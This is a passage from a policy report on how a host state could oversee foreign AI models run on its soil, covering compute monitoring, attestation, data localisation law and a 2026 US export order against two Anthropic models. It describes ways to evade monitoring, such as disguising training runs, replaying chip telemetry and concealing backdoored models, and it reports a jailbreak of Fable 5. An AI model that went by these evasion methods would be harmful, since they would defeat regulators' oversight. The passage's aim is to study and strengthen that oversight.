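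Companies already sell versions of these arrangements. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, which is separate from the company's global network and run only by EU residents. Amazon still owns it through German subsidiaries, so a foreign model there would fall under the second arrangement. The French companies S3NS and Bleu run clouds built on Google's and Microsoft's technology. They provide the domestic operator for the third arrangement, though they mainly aim to protect customers' data, not a developer's weights.

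OpenAI offers to help governments build data centres that can run its models locally, but Meinhardt and colleagues found that its offers do not let customers inspect or modify the underlying systems. A government could have the models running on its territory and still know no more about their inner workings than any other customer.

Cloud companies also sell systems with no connection to their global networks, mostly for defence and intelligence work. This makes it harder for the supplier to turn the systems off remotely, but Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about how isolated some of them are. The customer still needs some way to get updates.

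### Monitoring what the machines do

Inspectors learn little from visiting a data centre if they can see only the server cabinets. Researchers have proposed several ways to find out who is using the chips and for what.

| Mechanism | What the overseer learns | What it needs | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identification | Who rents the chips | Identity checks and a duty to keep records | Providers already collect most of the data |
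| Reporting of large workloads | How much computing each customer has bought or used | Billing records, chip counts and a way to check declarations | Rough estimates are possible now; thorough checks are not routine |
| Telling training from inference | Whether a chip is changing a model or only running one | Readings that the operator cannot fake | Laboratory tests |
| Network recording with recomputation | Whether the declared model produced a reply | Taps on all outside connections, guards and a sealed computer room | Designs on paper |
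| Attestation | Which software a chip has loaded | Suitable chips, a registered fingerprint and trust in the chip maker | Hardware on sale; small trials for oversight |

### Identifying customers

A host state can require data centre operators to know who rents their chips, much as banks have to know their customers. The operator collects the customer's name, registration papers, payment details and network addresses, and checks them against official documents. If a customer wants enough chips to train a large model, the operator also finds out who ultimately owns the company. It keeps the records for the regulator.

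In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) think this is probably feasible, because cloud companies already collect most of this information and few customers rent chips on that scale. They base this on interviews and published privacy policies, and have not tested it on customers who lie. Customers can fake many of these details or rent through a front company, and banks still have the same problem after decades of practice. Some banks commission intelligence reports on the owners of high-risk customers, and data centres could do the same.

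Knowing who rents the chips reveals little about who uses a model hosted on them. If Anthropic rented chips in Kigali, the operator would record Anthropic as its customer. The clinics and companies sending questions to Claude would be Anthropic's customers, and a regulator that wanted to know about them would have to impose a separate duty on Anthropic. Heim and colleagues' proposal does not cover services that sell access to a ready-made model.

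### Adding up the computing

The operator can estimate how much computing a customer has done from its bills:

operations = N × r × u × t,

where N is the number of chips, r is the most operations each can do per second, u is the share of that peak they reach in practice, and t is the rental time in seconds. If u is 1, the result is an upper limit. Readings from the chips or the network can improve the estimate.

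Governments have used such totals to decide which developers must report. An American executive order required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ operations until the government rescinded it in January 2025 (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). California's SB 53 uses the same threshold. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of this size takes about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 90 days at 34% of their peak speed. That looks high, because at the H100's usual rating of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, 38,000 chips would be enough.

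Either way, the threshold is too high to be useful to a small host. A data centre in Kigali with 1,000 H100s would need over nine years to reach it. Rwanda would do better to ask for a report on any customer that uses, say, a tenth of a site's chips for a week, whether for training or inference.

A customer can also stay below a threshold by training part of a model at one company and part at another. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest recording the rate of computing as well as the total, since a customer using an unusually large number of chips stands out even if it leaves before reaching the threshold. The companies would still have to report to the same regulator, or regulators in different countries would have to share the reports they receive.

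A stricter approach is to account for all the chips. The operator declares every workload, the inspectors re-run a sample to check the declarations, and they subtract the verified total from the computation the site could have done. If little is left over, there was no room for a large secret workload. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this approach as moderately feasible within a year. It also warns that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared as 10²⁵ operations may have used 1.5 × 10²⁵. Inspectors could then suspect an honest operator of hiding a workload, and a dishonest operator could pass off a hidden workload as repeated calculations.

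### Telling training from inference

A regulator that has approved a server for answering questions may want to know if someone starts using it to retrain the model. Training leaves physical traces. When the model answers a question, which is called inference, the chip runs data forward through the model once for each step of the answer. In training, the chip also works backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change, then updates the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass.

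Rahman and Tajdari tried to detect training using nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. None of these readings reveals the data or the weights. The researchers ran 162 workloads on nine types of chip and built a classifier that recognised training with 98.2% accuracy. They also devised 20 ways to disguise training, including mixing it with inference and making it look like cryptocurrency mining. When the type of disguise was missing from its training data, the classifier was right 92.2% of the time on average, but only 43–87% of the time on the hardest cases.

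Even with the accuracy of the good results, the classifier would raise many false alarms. It mistook other work for training about 3% of the time, so a single check of 1,000 chips all doing inference could raise about 30 alarms. The regulator could require several alarms in a row before sending an inspector, but a workload with a persistent quirk that the classifier mistakes for training would raise an alarm at every check.

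The method also fails if the operator can alter the readings. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Saleh K. (2026) notes that current chips provide few readings an outsider can trust. An operator could replay yesterday's inference readings while training a model today.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped their own probe around a chip's power cables. They recorded 930 five-second samples of ordinary work from 17 open-weight models and 25 other kinds of program. Their classifier distinguished between training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

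Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it down by 28% to 69%. For each disguise, they trained a classifier on the other three. This caught three of the four disguises at least 99% of the time. The exception mixed ordinary inference with LoRA, the light form of retraining that Chauvin and colleagues also found hard to detect through an API. The classifier caught that disguise only 48–88% of the time, but they raised this to at least 98% by adding a rule that looks for the brief dip in power when the chip updates the weights.

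This is promising, but the tests used a single chip and models of at most 21 billion weights, and leading models run on many chips at once. Somebody also has to install and guard the probes, probably with continuous on-site monitoring.

An importing state is more likely to face someone lightly retraining an open-weight model to remove its refusals than someone secretly training a frontier model in Kigali. This retraining is also the hardest case to catch, because it takes few chips and little time. A system can also become more dangerous without further training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being useful to regulators as models gain more ability from extra computation during use.

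### Recording traffic and running it again

None of these methods shows which model answered a clinician. A more ambitious proposal would show this by recording the traffic and later repeating some of the calculations. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft published online for criticism, describes the steps.

1. Splitters copy the light in the fibre-optic cables that connect a group of servers to the outside. Simple devices turn the copied traffic into hashes, which are short digital fingerprints.
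2. The regulator receives only the hashes. The operator keeps the traffic, or a way to reproduce it, along with a list of what each part contains.
3. Later, the regulator picks some hashes at random and asks for the traffic behind them.
4. The operator loads that traffic into a sealed computer room on the site, where computers belonging to each side check it against the hashes.
5. The computers run the declared model again with the same prompt and settings, and compare the result with the recorded reply.
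6. If both sides' computers agree, only the verdict leaves the room.

A dishonest provider would find it much harder to save the genuine model for the auditor's prompts if it had to commit to a record of every reply before knowing which ones the regulator will check. If 3,000 randomly chosen replies all match the genuine model's output, the regulator can use the 3/n rule to conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 replies came from another model. The test prompts are also real ones, so there is no artificial test for the model to recognise.

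*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that tapping the connections of individual chips would be very difficult, partly because those connections carry terabytes per second. Connections between servers carry closer to 100 gigabytes per second and are easier to modify, but tapping them reveals less. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a design for sites with 100,000 chips or more, with taps on every connection between the data centre and the outside world. These taps make it hard to get the results of a secret workload out of the building, but they do not directly prevent the workload from running.

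Such a system is unlikely to be on sale next year. It requires guards, cabling inspections, and sensors to detect hidden radio signals. The draft's target is to keep the cost below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%, but these figures are not measurements. Chips can give slightly different results when they repeat a calculation, so the two sides need to agree on what counts as a match. If a check fails, they have to establish whether someone cheated or a machine malfunctioned.

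The design is for rival powers such as the United States and China, which each assume that the other's spies will attack the equipment. A health ministry and its supplier could use a simpler one. The ministry's gateway already records its prompts and the replies, so the ministry can check its own traffic without a tap. It would still need a trusted place to rerun a sample of those prompts with the registered weights, and the developer would have to supply the settings and any hidden reasoning. This would be a useful pilot for Rwanda because it would cover only one customer and a few hundred requests.

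### Attestation and encrypted weights

Attestation is a quicker way to check which model is running. It is part of confidential computing, the technology behind the secure enclaves that could let auditors study a model without taking a copy. Heim and colleagues list Nvidia's H100 and data-centre processors from AMD and Intel among the chips that support it.

Suppose Anthropic agreed to put Claude's encrypted weights on such chips in Kigali. Each chip has a secret key from its manufacturer. When the server starts, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with that key. Anthropic checks the signature from San Francisco and, if the software is right, sends the key that decrypts the weights. The chip decrypts them only inside its protected area. Rwanda's regulator could ask for the same signed fingerprint and compare it with one Anthropic had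 registered.

Attestation checks whether a valid signature matches the registered fingerprint exactly, whereas the other tests are statistical. The regulator could therefore detect even a switch to a neighbouring version of the same model, which outside tests often miss. But if the fingerprint covers only the program that loads the weights, Anthropic could load different weights without changing it. The regulator should therefore ask for fingerprints of the weights, the filters and any system prompt that the developer adds, as well as the program. Even then, attestation identifies the model without showing that it is safe, because a model with a backdoor can still match its registered fingerprint.

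The regulator also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. *A system overview* argues that rival states are unlikely to do so, because a manufacturer may be unable to resist foreign governments or its own. Researchers have shown that sabotage during a chip's production can be nearly impossible to see, even with an electron microscope. A developer is unlikely to sabotage a chip to hide a routine update from a health ministry. But if Rwanda fears that American intelligence has planted a secret switch in an American model, a signature from an American chip is weak reassurance.

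### Why the host still cannot look inside

Encryption makes a model's weights harder to steal, which may persuade a developer to host them in another country. But it works by preventing the people who own and run the servers from seeing what is on them, so an inspector with physical access can't see it either.

Rwanda could therefore have Claude on its territory and still have only black-box access. The encrypted area can hide the weights, prompts, replies and full reasoning from the operator. The inspectors could count the chips, measure their power draw, switch them off and check the attestation, but they could not search for a backdoor, turn off the filters or find out why the model recommended routine screening for a patient who needed a second test.

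Leaving the weights unencrypted might not solve this. In the second arrangement, the foreign cloud company may be able to read them, but its contract with the developer probably forbids sharing them. If Rwanda tried to compel disclosure or seize the servers, the developer could remotely delete the copy in Kigali, perhaps before the police arrived, and serve its customers from elsewhere.

One way around this is to run the regulator's tests inside the encrypted area. The regulator and the developer would both sign each test program, and the protected software would accept only programs with both signatures. A test could, for example, look for internal signs that the model recognises when it is being tested.

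The same test could run in an enclave in the developer's own country, but a local server lets the regulator tie the test more closely to the service. In Kigali, the regulator could insist on running its test at a time it chooses, on the machines that serve the health ministry.

### What law and contracts have to add

The regulator first needs a legal right to enter data centres, including foreign-owned ones, and to demand records without giving the operator time to change them. The law should make a company with staff and property in the country responsible for keeping those records. A domestic operator is useful even if it can't read the weights, because a Rwandan court can fine it or question its engineers.

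That company can only hand over records that exist. Encryption may hide prompts and replies from the operator, so the ministry's gateway should record each prompt before it enters the protected area and each reply after it leaves. The operator can separately log the time, the customer, the number of chips and each attestation.

Version control needs its own rule. The developer could register the fingerprints of every new version before putting it into service. An exception would let the developer fix an urgent security flaw first and tell the regulator within a day. The operator would set its machines to refuse any version not on the register.

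This would also let the regulator stop one model without shutting down everything else. Heim and colleagues judged it highly feasible for a cloud company to cut off a customer, but impossible at the time to block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. With registered fingerprints, the regulator could order the operator to stop one version of Claude and leave an older one running for the clinics.

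The right to run tests inside the protected area has to be in the contract before the developer installs its weights, because the software has to allow for the tests. The contract should say who writes the tests, how quickly the developer has to approve them, how much data the tests may release and what happens if the developer refuses one. Without a deadline, the developer could block a test by never finishing its review. A state with a law like the EU's Article 92 could use it to back up the contract, and could switch off the local servers if the developer did not comply.

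The hardest promise to secure is that the service will continue if the developer withdraws. In the third arrangement, the chips need a decryption key each time they start, so the developer can end the service by withholding the key. The contract could require six months' notice, or have a third party hold a spare key and release it under agreed conditions. But if the US government repeated its export order of June 2026, Anthropic, as an American company, would probably have to withdraw Claude from Kigali whatever the contract said, and a key holder with business in the United States might be afraid to release the spare.

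The ministry could prepare for this by keeping an open-weight model on the same site and regularly testing it on the ministry's own screening cases. This model may be worse than Claude, and the ministry would have to run it without the developer's help, but the clinics could switch to it the same day.

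## Keeping data and logs under national law

Records stored on a server in Kigali can still leave Rwanda. The operator may send copies to a safety team in another country, or a foreign court may order the operator's parent company to hand them over. The regulator needs to know who can read each record and which courts have jurisdiction over that person.

### Records a court may need

| Record | Who usually holds it | Why the regulator wants its own courts to reach it |
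|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | The customer and, for some weeks, the service | To establish what the model told a patient, even if the ministry would rather not say |
| Agent action logs | The customer, the developer and the operators of the systems the agent used | To decide who is responsible for an unauthorised change |
| Fine-tuning data | The customer and the company that retrains the model | To check whether the customer's own examples taught the model an error |
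| Private test sets | The regulator and any company that runs the tests | To punish a leak that lets a developer train on the questions |
| Incident evidence | The developer and the host | To stop anyone deleting it and to use it at a trial |

A developer can provide most of these voluntarily, but a court can forbid deletion and punish a false answer. The transcripts of the Medicare intrusion were in the United States, so Australia lacked that power over them and had to rely on OpenAI's changing account of them.

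### Storage, processing, staff and keys

A company that promises "data residency" may mean only that it stores data in the country, not that it runs the model or administers the system there. The service can still send a prompt abroad for inference and bring the reply back for storage, and an engineer in California with the right password can read a file stored in Kigali. Whoever controls the encryption keys decides whether a person who obtains the stored file can read it.

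Rwanda's 2021 data protection law requires organisations to store personal data in Rwanda unless the national cybersecurity authority has given them a certificate to store it elsewhere. Anthropic's own API stores data only in the United States, so the health ministry would probably need a certificate to send patients' details through it. The certificate would make the arrangement lawful but would not give a Rwandan court any power over the servers.

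### One prompt under a residency promise

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has advertised a Rwandan region, so this example uses a public hospital in Lyon that wants its data to stay in Europe. A doctor there asks a model to summarise a patient's file.

1. The hospital's software sends the text along with account details. OpenAI's platform documentation in late 2025 excluded account and usage data from its residency promise if they contained no customer content. The names of departments and the times of their requests could therefore leave Europe even if the patient's file did not.

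2. The service runs the model. At that time, OpenAI did this inside the region for customers that chose Europe, but in countries such as Japan and India it promised only local storage. Anthropic's own API has no European option, so the hospital would have to reach Claude through a cloud company. Amazon Bedrock can keep the request in the EU. Microsoft also offers Claude in its Copilot assistant, but when it made Anthropic a subprocessor (a company that handles customers' data on its behalf) in January 2026, it left Claude outside its promise to keep European customers' data in Europe.

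3. The model may call a tool. If it searches the web, the search company receives a query that may contain details from the file, under that company's own terms.

4. A classifier may flag the text, and staff at Anthropic or AWS may then review the copy that their company keeps for about 30 days. Even if that copy is stored in Europe, EU data protection authorities treat it as a transfer when a reviewer opens the file from outside.

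5. The service deletes its copy, unless a court intervenes. In May 2025, a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT and API output that it would otherwise have deleted, because the *New York Times* was suing it for copyright infringement. The order affected users far outside the United States and lasted until September.

The hospital can avoid much of this by negotiating zero retention, under which the service deletes the text once it has answered. OpenAI exempted API customers with such agreements from the New York order. But zero retention also deletes the developer's evidence. If the summary leaves out an allergy and the patient dies, the only full record may be the hospital's own log.

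### Why the server's location does not settle the matter

The CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in March 2018, requires a provider to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data are inside or outside the United States. The Act ended a dispute that began when American prosecutors obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's account. Microsoft refused to hand over the emails it stored in Dublin, and an appeals court agreed that the warrant did not cover them.

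The Act covers companies that provide communications, storage or computer processing to the public, which probably includes AI services that answer customers' requests. It applies if an American court has jurisdiction over the company. American courts clearly have jurisdiction over Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon, and may have it over a European company that does enough business in the United States. Prosecutors need a valid legal order, which for the content of messages is usually a warrant based on probable cause. The Act gives them no general right to search a company's files.

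Other countries claim similar powers. In September 2025, an Ontario court upheld an order requiring the French cloud company OVHcloud to produce customer data from servers in France, Britain and Australia. OVHcloud argued that French law prohibited it from complying directly.

Other American laws besides the CLOUD Act also matter. Legal 500's *De overheid bouwt haar eigen cloud* (2026), about the Dutch government's plans for its own cloud, cites section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and Executive Order 12333, which authorise intelligence collection. Section 702 allows the US government to compel American providers to help it monitor foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person.

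### Contesting an order

A provider can challenge an American order as too broad or improperly issued, or ask prosecutors to go to the customer instead. The CLOUD Act adds another ground for a challenge, which applies only if the customer is a foreigner living outside the United States and complying would risk breaking the law of a country that has a data agreement with Washington. The provider has 14 days to file this challenge. The judge then weighs the interests of both governments, the importance of the evidence and whether investigators could get it another way.

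Britain's agreement took effect in October 2022 and Australia's in January 2024. Rwanda has no such agreement, so a provider defending the health ministry's data would have to rely on the older and less predictable principle that courts should respect other countries' laws. A secrecy order may also prevent the provider from telling the ministry.

These agreements also help foreign police. American law generally forbids American providers to give the content of messages directly to a foreign government, but under an agreement, British police can now send an order straight to the company when they investigate a serious crime. Police in countries without an agreement normally have to go through the American government, and a White House review group estimated in 2013 that this took about ten months on average. By then, a service that keeps text for 30 days would have deleted it, unless someone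 had asked it to preserve the evidence.

The agreements cover serious crime, so they would help an AI regulator less than they would help the police. A model that repeatedly misreads smear results may harm patients without anyone committing a crime. But American law allows a provider to disclose a customer's text if the customer consents. The ministry could therefore use its contract to consent in advance and to require the supplier to give the ministry's records to the regulator.

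### What Microsoft told the French Senate

On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, to guarantee under oath that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the American government without French approval. He said that he could not, but that no such transfer had ever happened. He added that Microsoft would challenge an unfounded request but would have to comply with a valid one.

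Six days later, Microsoft announced new European cloud options. European staff would approve and monitor engineers' remote access, a tamper-evident log would record it, and customers could keep their encryption keys on hardware they controlled. These measures make secret or careless access less likely, but an American court can still order Microsoft to disclose whatever the company can read.

That September, the EU's General Court left in force the decision that lets companies send personal data to certified American firms. It dismissed a challenge by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, who then appealed. The ruling concerned whether the United States adequately protects Europeans' data, so it did not stop American courts from issuing orders under the CLOUD Act.

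### What customer-held keys protect

The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes between data at rest (in storage), in motion (travelling over a network) and in use. Encryption protects the first two well. If the Kigali ministry encrypts its logs before uploading them and keeps the key on its own hardware, the cloud company can give a court only scrambled text. The CLOUD Act does not require providers to be able to decrypt their customers' data.

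Inference is harder to protect because the service decrypts the prompt before running it through the model, and whoever controls that process can usually copy the text. Methods for computing on encrypted text exist, but they are far too slow for large models. Confidential computing can prevent the machine's operator from reading the text, but if the protected software saves a copy for safety review, the reviewers can still read it.

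Customer-held keys still reduce how much is exposed. Suppose the ministry's screening software handles 10,000 cases a month and the ministry keeps five years of logs. Without the keys, an order to the cloud company could reach 600,000 cases. With them, the order could reach only the text that the AI service still holds, about 10,000 cases if the service keeps everything for 30 days. But if the ministry lost the key and had no backup, it could never read its own evidence again.

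### Localisation rules

Governments that pass localisation laws differ in what they require to stay and in how easily it can leave.

| Rule | What has to stay in the territory | Main way out |
|---|---|---|
| Rwanda's 2021 data protection law | Stored personal data | A certificate from the cybersecurity authority |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | Personal and important data that operators of critical infrastructure collect in China | A security assessment before export |
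| The EU's general data protection law (GDPR) | Nothing, but exports of personal data need a legal basis | A decision that the other country protects data adequately, or approved contract terms |
| The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, level 1 | Customer data in public bodies' cloud services, including metadata and telemetry | An explicit request by the public body |

These rules mainly concern location. The stricter levels of the proposed EU act also cover staff, ownership and foreign law.

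### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published on 3 June, would create four "assurance levels" for cloud services sold to public bodies. It responds to a market in which three non-EU companies hold over 70% and European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. The Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) set out the criteria for each level, and a service must also meet those for all lower levels.

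| Level | Data | Staff and support | Foreign control of the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stay in the EU unless the public body asks otherwise | Support can come from abroad, with safeguards | Allowed, if foreign law does not require the provider to report software flaws to that government before attackers are known to have used them |
| 2 | As level 1; data from using the service may not leave the EU or train a foreign entity's AI | Staff and support in the EU | Allowed, if the provider shows that it has prevented foreign access and disruption |
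| 3 | As level 2 | Staff are EU citizens | Not allowed, unless the Commission has approved the foreign country |
| 4 | At least as level 3 | At least as level 3 | No foreign interference, and full control over the software supply chain |

American companies could keep most of their current business. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response To US AI Bans* reports the Commission's working assumption that about 70% of existing public-sector workloads would need only level 1, which the large American providers can broadly meet from their European data centres. Mondaq's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers For Software* puts the share of public services that need level 4 at 1%. It also quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, saying that the CLOUD Act makes the stricter requirements "difficult to reach".

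Level 2 could be a particular problem for American AI models. It requires a foreign-controlled provider to show it has prevented foreign access to customer data, which is close to the guarantee Carniaux could not give. A storage provider might satisfy an auditor by letting customers hold the encryption keys, but an AI model has to process unencrypted text, so its provider would need a stronger argument, perhaps based on confidential computing.

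The United States looks unlikely to be approved for level 3. Among other conditions, the Commission would have to find that the country has no measures that impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology or compel a provider to disrupt its service. The US government barred foreigners from Claude Fable 5 nine days after the Commission published its proposal.

Dutch officials have had similar worries about being cut off. Legal 500 reports that American sanctions contributed to the bankruptcy of Amsterdam Trade Bank, and that an American company closed the email account of the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor. That company, Microsoft, denies that it stopped serving the court. The Dutch government is building its own cloud service in its own data centres, with the first migrations due in 2027 and wider use between 2028 and 2030.

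The proposal's investigative powers may be its most useful part for an AI overseer. National authorities could demand information from cloud providers, inspect their premises, copy records and question staff, but only to check whether a provider meets its assurance level, not whether a model is safe. Only the country where the provider has its main establishment could enforce the rules. If an American company's European head office were in Ireland, a French authority with suspicions would have to ask the Irish one to investigate, and might wait two months for its assessment.

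The annexes also require source-code audits of security-relevant foreign components from level 2 upwards. These audits could cover the software that serves a foreign model but perhaps not the model's weights, because EU law defines software as computer code and weights are numbers. The criteria do not cover hardware, so a level 4 service could run on American chips.

### The dispute over the proposal

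The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that several EU stakeholders support the proposal, while critics, mostly from outside the EU, complain that it is discriminatory. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), Irion and Open Future's Zuzanna Warso make the opposite criticism, arguing that the Commission treats dependence on foreign companies as an information-security problem and that its proposal is more likely to preserve the status quo than to build a European alternative. The estimate that 70% of workloads need only level 1 supports their argument.

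The exceptions could weaken the levels further. At levels 1 to 3, a public body can ask for its data to leave the EU. Eurosmart (2026), an industry group for digital security, wants to remove this option at levels 2 and 3. A public body can also buy a service outside the system if no adequate alternative exists or if compliance would cost disproportionately more. Since the strongest AI models are American, a hospital could often argue that it has no adequate alternative.

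The proposal is not yet law. Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) reports that the Parliament's two lead negotiators presented their draft in November, with a committee vote planned for mid-March 2027 and a plenary vote in April. They want common standards and accredited auditors, to stop companies from seeking out the most lenient country. According to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*, the negotiators would also require private companies in critical sectors to assess whether their critical activities need level 2 or higher. Mondaq expects final adoption in late 2027 at the earliest, and the rules would apply about a year later.

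### Data embassies

A small country can also store its data abroad while keeping them under its own law. In 2017, Estonia agreed with Luxembourg to set up a "data embassy", which holds copies of important government registers in a Luxembourg data centre. Local officials cannot enter the Estonian area without Estonia's permission. If someone attacks or destroys Estonia's own servers, the state can keep operating using the copies.

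The World Economic Forum proposes extending this idea to AI, because most economies cannot build everything they need at home. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in 2025 that would let foreign states apply their own law to data centres on Saudi territory. Under a similar arrangement, Rwanda could run an open-weight model in a partner country that has more chips, while Rwandan courts keep authority over the prompts and logs.

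Such a treaty binds the host state, but not the home state of the company that runs the machines. If Rwanda's data embassy in Luxembourg used an American cloud company, the company would still have to obey a valid CLOUD Act order for any data it could read. To avoid this, Rwanda would need to hold its own encryption keys and use either its own staff or an operator outside American jurisdiction. It would also depend on Luxembourg to keep its promise in a crisis, when Luxembourg's police could reach the building before Rwanda's diplomats.

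### Cost and security

Localisation costs money because companies cannot send work to whichever data centre is cheapest or least busy. Anthropic, for example, charges extra to keep inference in the United States. A small country may also have to pay for a second site as a backup.

Data stored only within a country can be lost. In September 2025, a fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files that had no backup elsewhere. Ukraine changed its law days before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 so that it could move government data to foreign clouds. Russian missiles could have destroyed the data if it had stayed in Ukraine.

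A small facility may also struggle to hire security staff, whereas a large cloud company can spread the cost of such staff over many customers. The World Economic Forum warns that running AI infrastructure at more sites gives attackers more targets. But a breach at a global provider can affect many countries at once. The ministry could reduce both risks by keeping the working copy of its logs in Kigali and an encrypted backup abroad, with the keys in Rwanda.

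### Surveillance by the state itself

A law that gives a country's courts access to chatbot records may also give its secret police access to them. These records can include people's questions about their illnesses, religion and politics. An American agency may be able to obtain a Rwandan journalist's conversations from a server abroad, but storing them there may still protect her from the Rwandan government, which can arrest her.

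Just Security's *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty*, by researchers at Freedom House, argues that state investment in domestic AI can strengthen censorship and surveillance, especially in authoritarian countries. They point out that China and Vietnam require both domestic and foreign developers' chatbots to follow the Communist Party's line. A scientist working on Iran's national AI platform said it was designed to work even if the country were cut off from the global internet.

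The researchers leave room for some localisation because they accept that states have a real interest in controlling where sensitive government data go. They recommend collecting as little data as possible and assessing the effects on human rights first. But these safeguards depend on courts and civil society groups that can challenge the government, and the danger is greatest in countries that lack them.

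This objection applies to Rwanda, which Freedom House rates "not free". In 2021, Amnesty International and its partners reported that Rwanda may have targeted more than 3,500 phone numbers with Pegasus spyware, though the government denied using it. A law limited to government use of AI would be safer than one that covered private conversations. It could bring the health ministry's logs under national law without requiring a copy of every citizen's chats, and require a judge's approval before the police could search even those logs. If Rwandan judges could not refuse the police, however, it would be safest to keep the logs short.

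### When evidence has to cross a border

Strict localisation can also obstruct the investigations it is meant to help. Suppose an agent in the Lyon hospital changes a patient's dose without permission. The hospital has the tool calls, but only the developer has the model's full reasoning, and a hospital in Toronto may have seen the same fault. Investigators need to compare the records from all three. The proposed EU criteria for level 2 forbid transfers of "data generated by using the audited service" outside the EU "in any case". Read literally, this could prevent the hospital's cloud provider from sending the relevant log to the developer, even at the hospital's request.

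Developers also look for misuse by comparing accounts across countries. An attacker who spreads an operation over ten countries may look harmless in each one, and local rules that prevent developers from combining their records would help that attacker. OpenAI and Anthropic were able to search their records for earlier intrusions because they stored those records centrally.

Lawmakers could solve much of this by authorizing urgent exports of evidence in advance. If approval took longer than the service's 30-day retention period, the matching record in the United States might already be gone. The hospital could send the request number, the agent's actions and the relevant part of the prompt, with the patient's name removed, and keep the original in France for the court. The recipient would agree to use the copy only for the investigation and delete it afterwards.

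## The case for domestic compute, its costs and the objections

Rwanda could bring the health ministry's logs under the jurisdiction of its own courts with an ordinary server and a good law. Supporters of domestic compute want countries to buy AI chips as well, which costs far more. They claim that a state can enforce its rules better when the machines are on its territory, and that its services and tests would keep running if a foreign government cut off supply. They also claim that the state's evaluators would have their own machines, and that developers who need its data centres would have to negotiate with the state. Each claim needs its own evidence, so a country could accept one and reject the others.

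### Enforcing the rules

A host state can inspect and switch off the machines on its territory, but states have also enforced rules against foreign AI companies without hosting their machines. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI had no data centre in Italy, but it cooperated because it wanted Italian customers. It blocked Italian users, added privacy notices and an age check, and reopened the service about four weeks later.

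In January 2025, the same authority issued a similar order against the companies behind DeepSeek. The companies had told the authority that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. An Italian data centre would have given the authority something to inspect or shut down, but a company that denies a country's law applies to it has little reason to build one there.

Domestic compute adds less to enforcement against foreign developers than its supporters suggest. It adds more when a local company runs an open-weight model, because the company, the machines and the weights are then all within the state's jurisdiction.

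### The order of 12 June 2026

The best evidence on whether domestic compute keeps services available comes from the three weeks when the United States cut off two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both on 9 June, built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of cybersecurity partners.

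Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, at 5.21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June. According to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, Anthropic could no longer give either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world without a licence, or it would risk criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary, but cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence.

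The Harvard Law Review identifies this as an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular product without first publishing a general rule. According to the National Law Review, the letter was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it had to disable both models for all customers. It later explained that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

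Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the reason for it. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and make it find software vulnerabilities. In its statement, Anthropic called this a narrow jailbreak and argued that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

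Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the company's later tests, less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model that Anthropic tried, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one demonstration of an attack. If that is right, the order did not keep this technique from anyone. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, in a dispute about its own product. *Anthropic's AI shutdown and the risk to Canada's data centres* reports that the White House gave a second reason, that the model had reached a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese government. A source close to Anthropic disputes this.

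### How allied governments reacted

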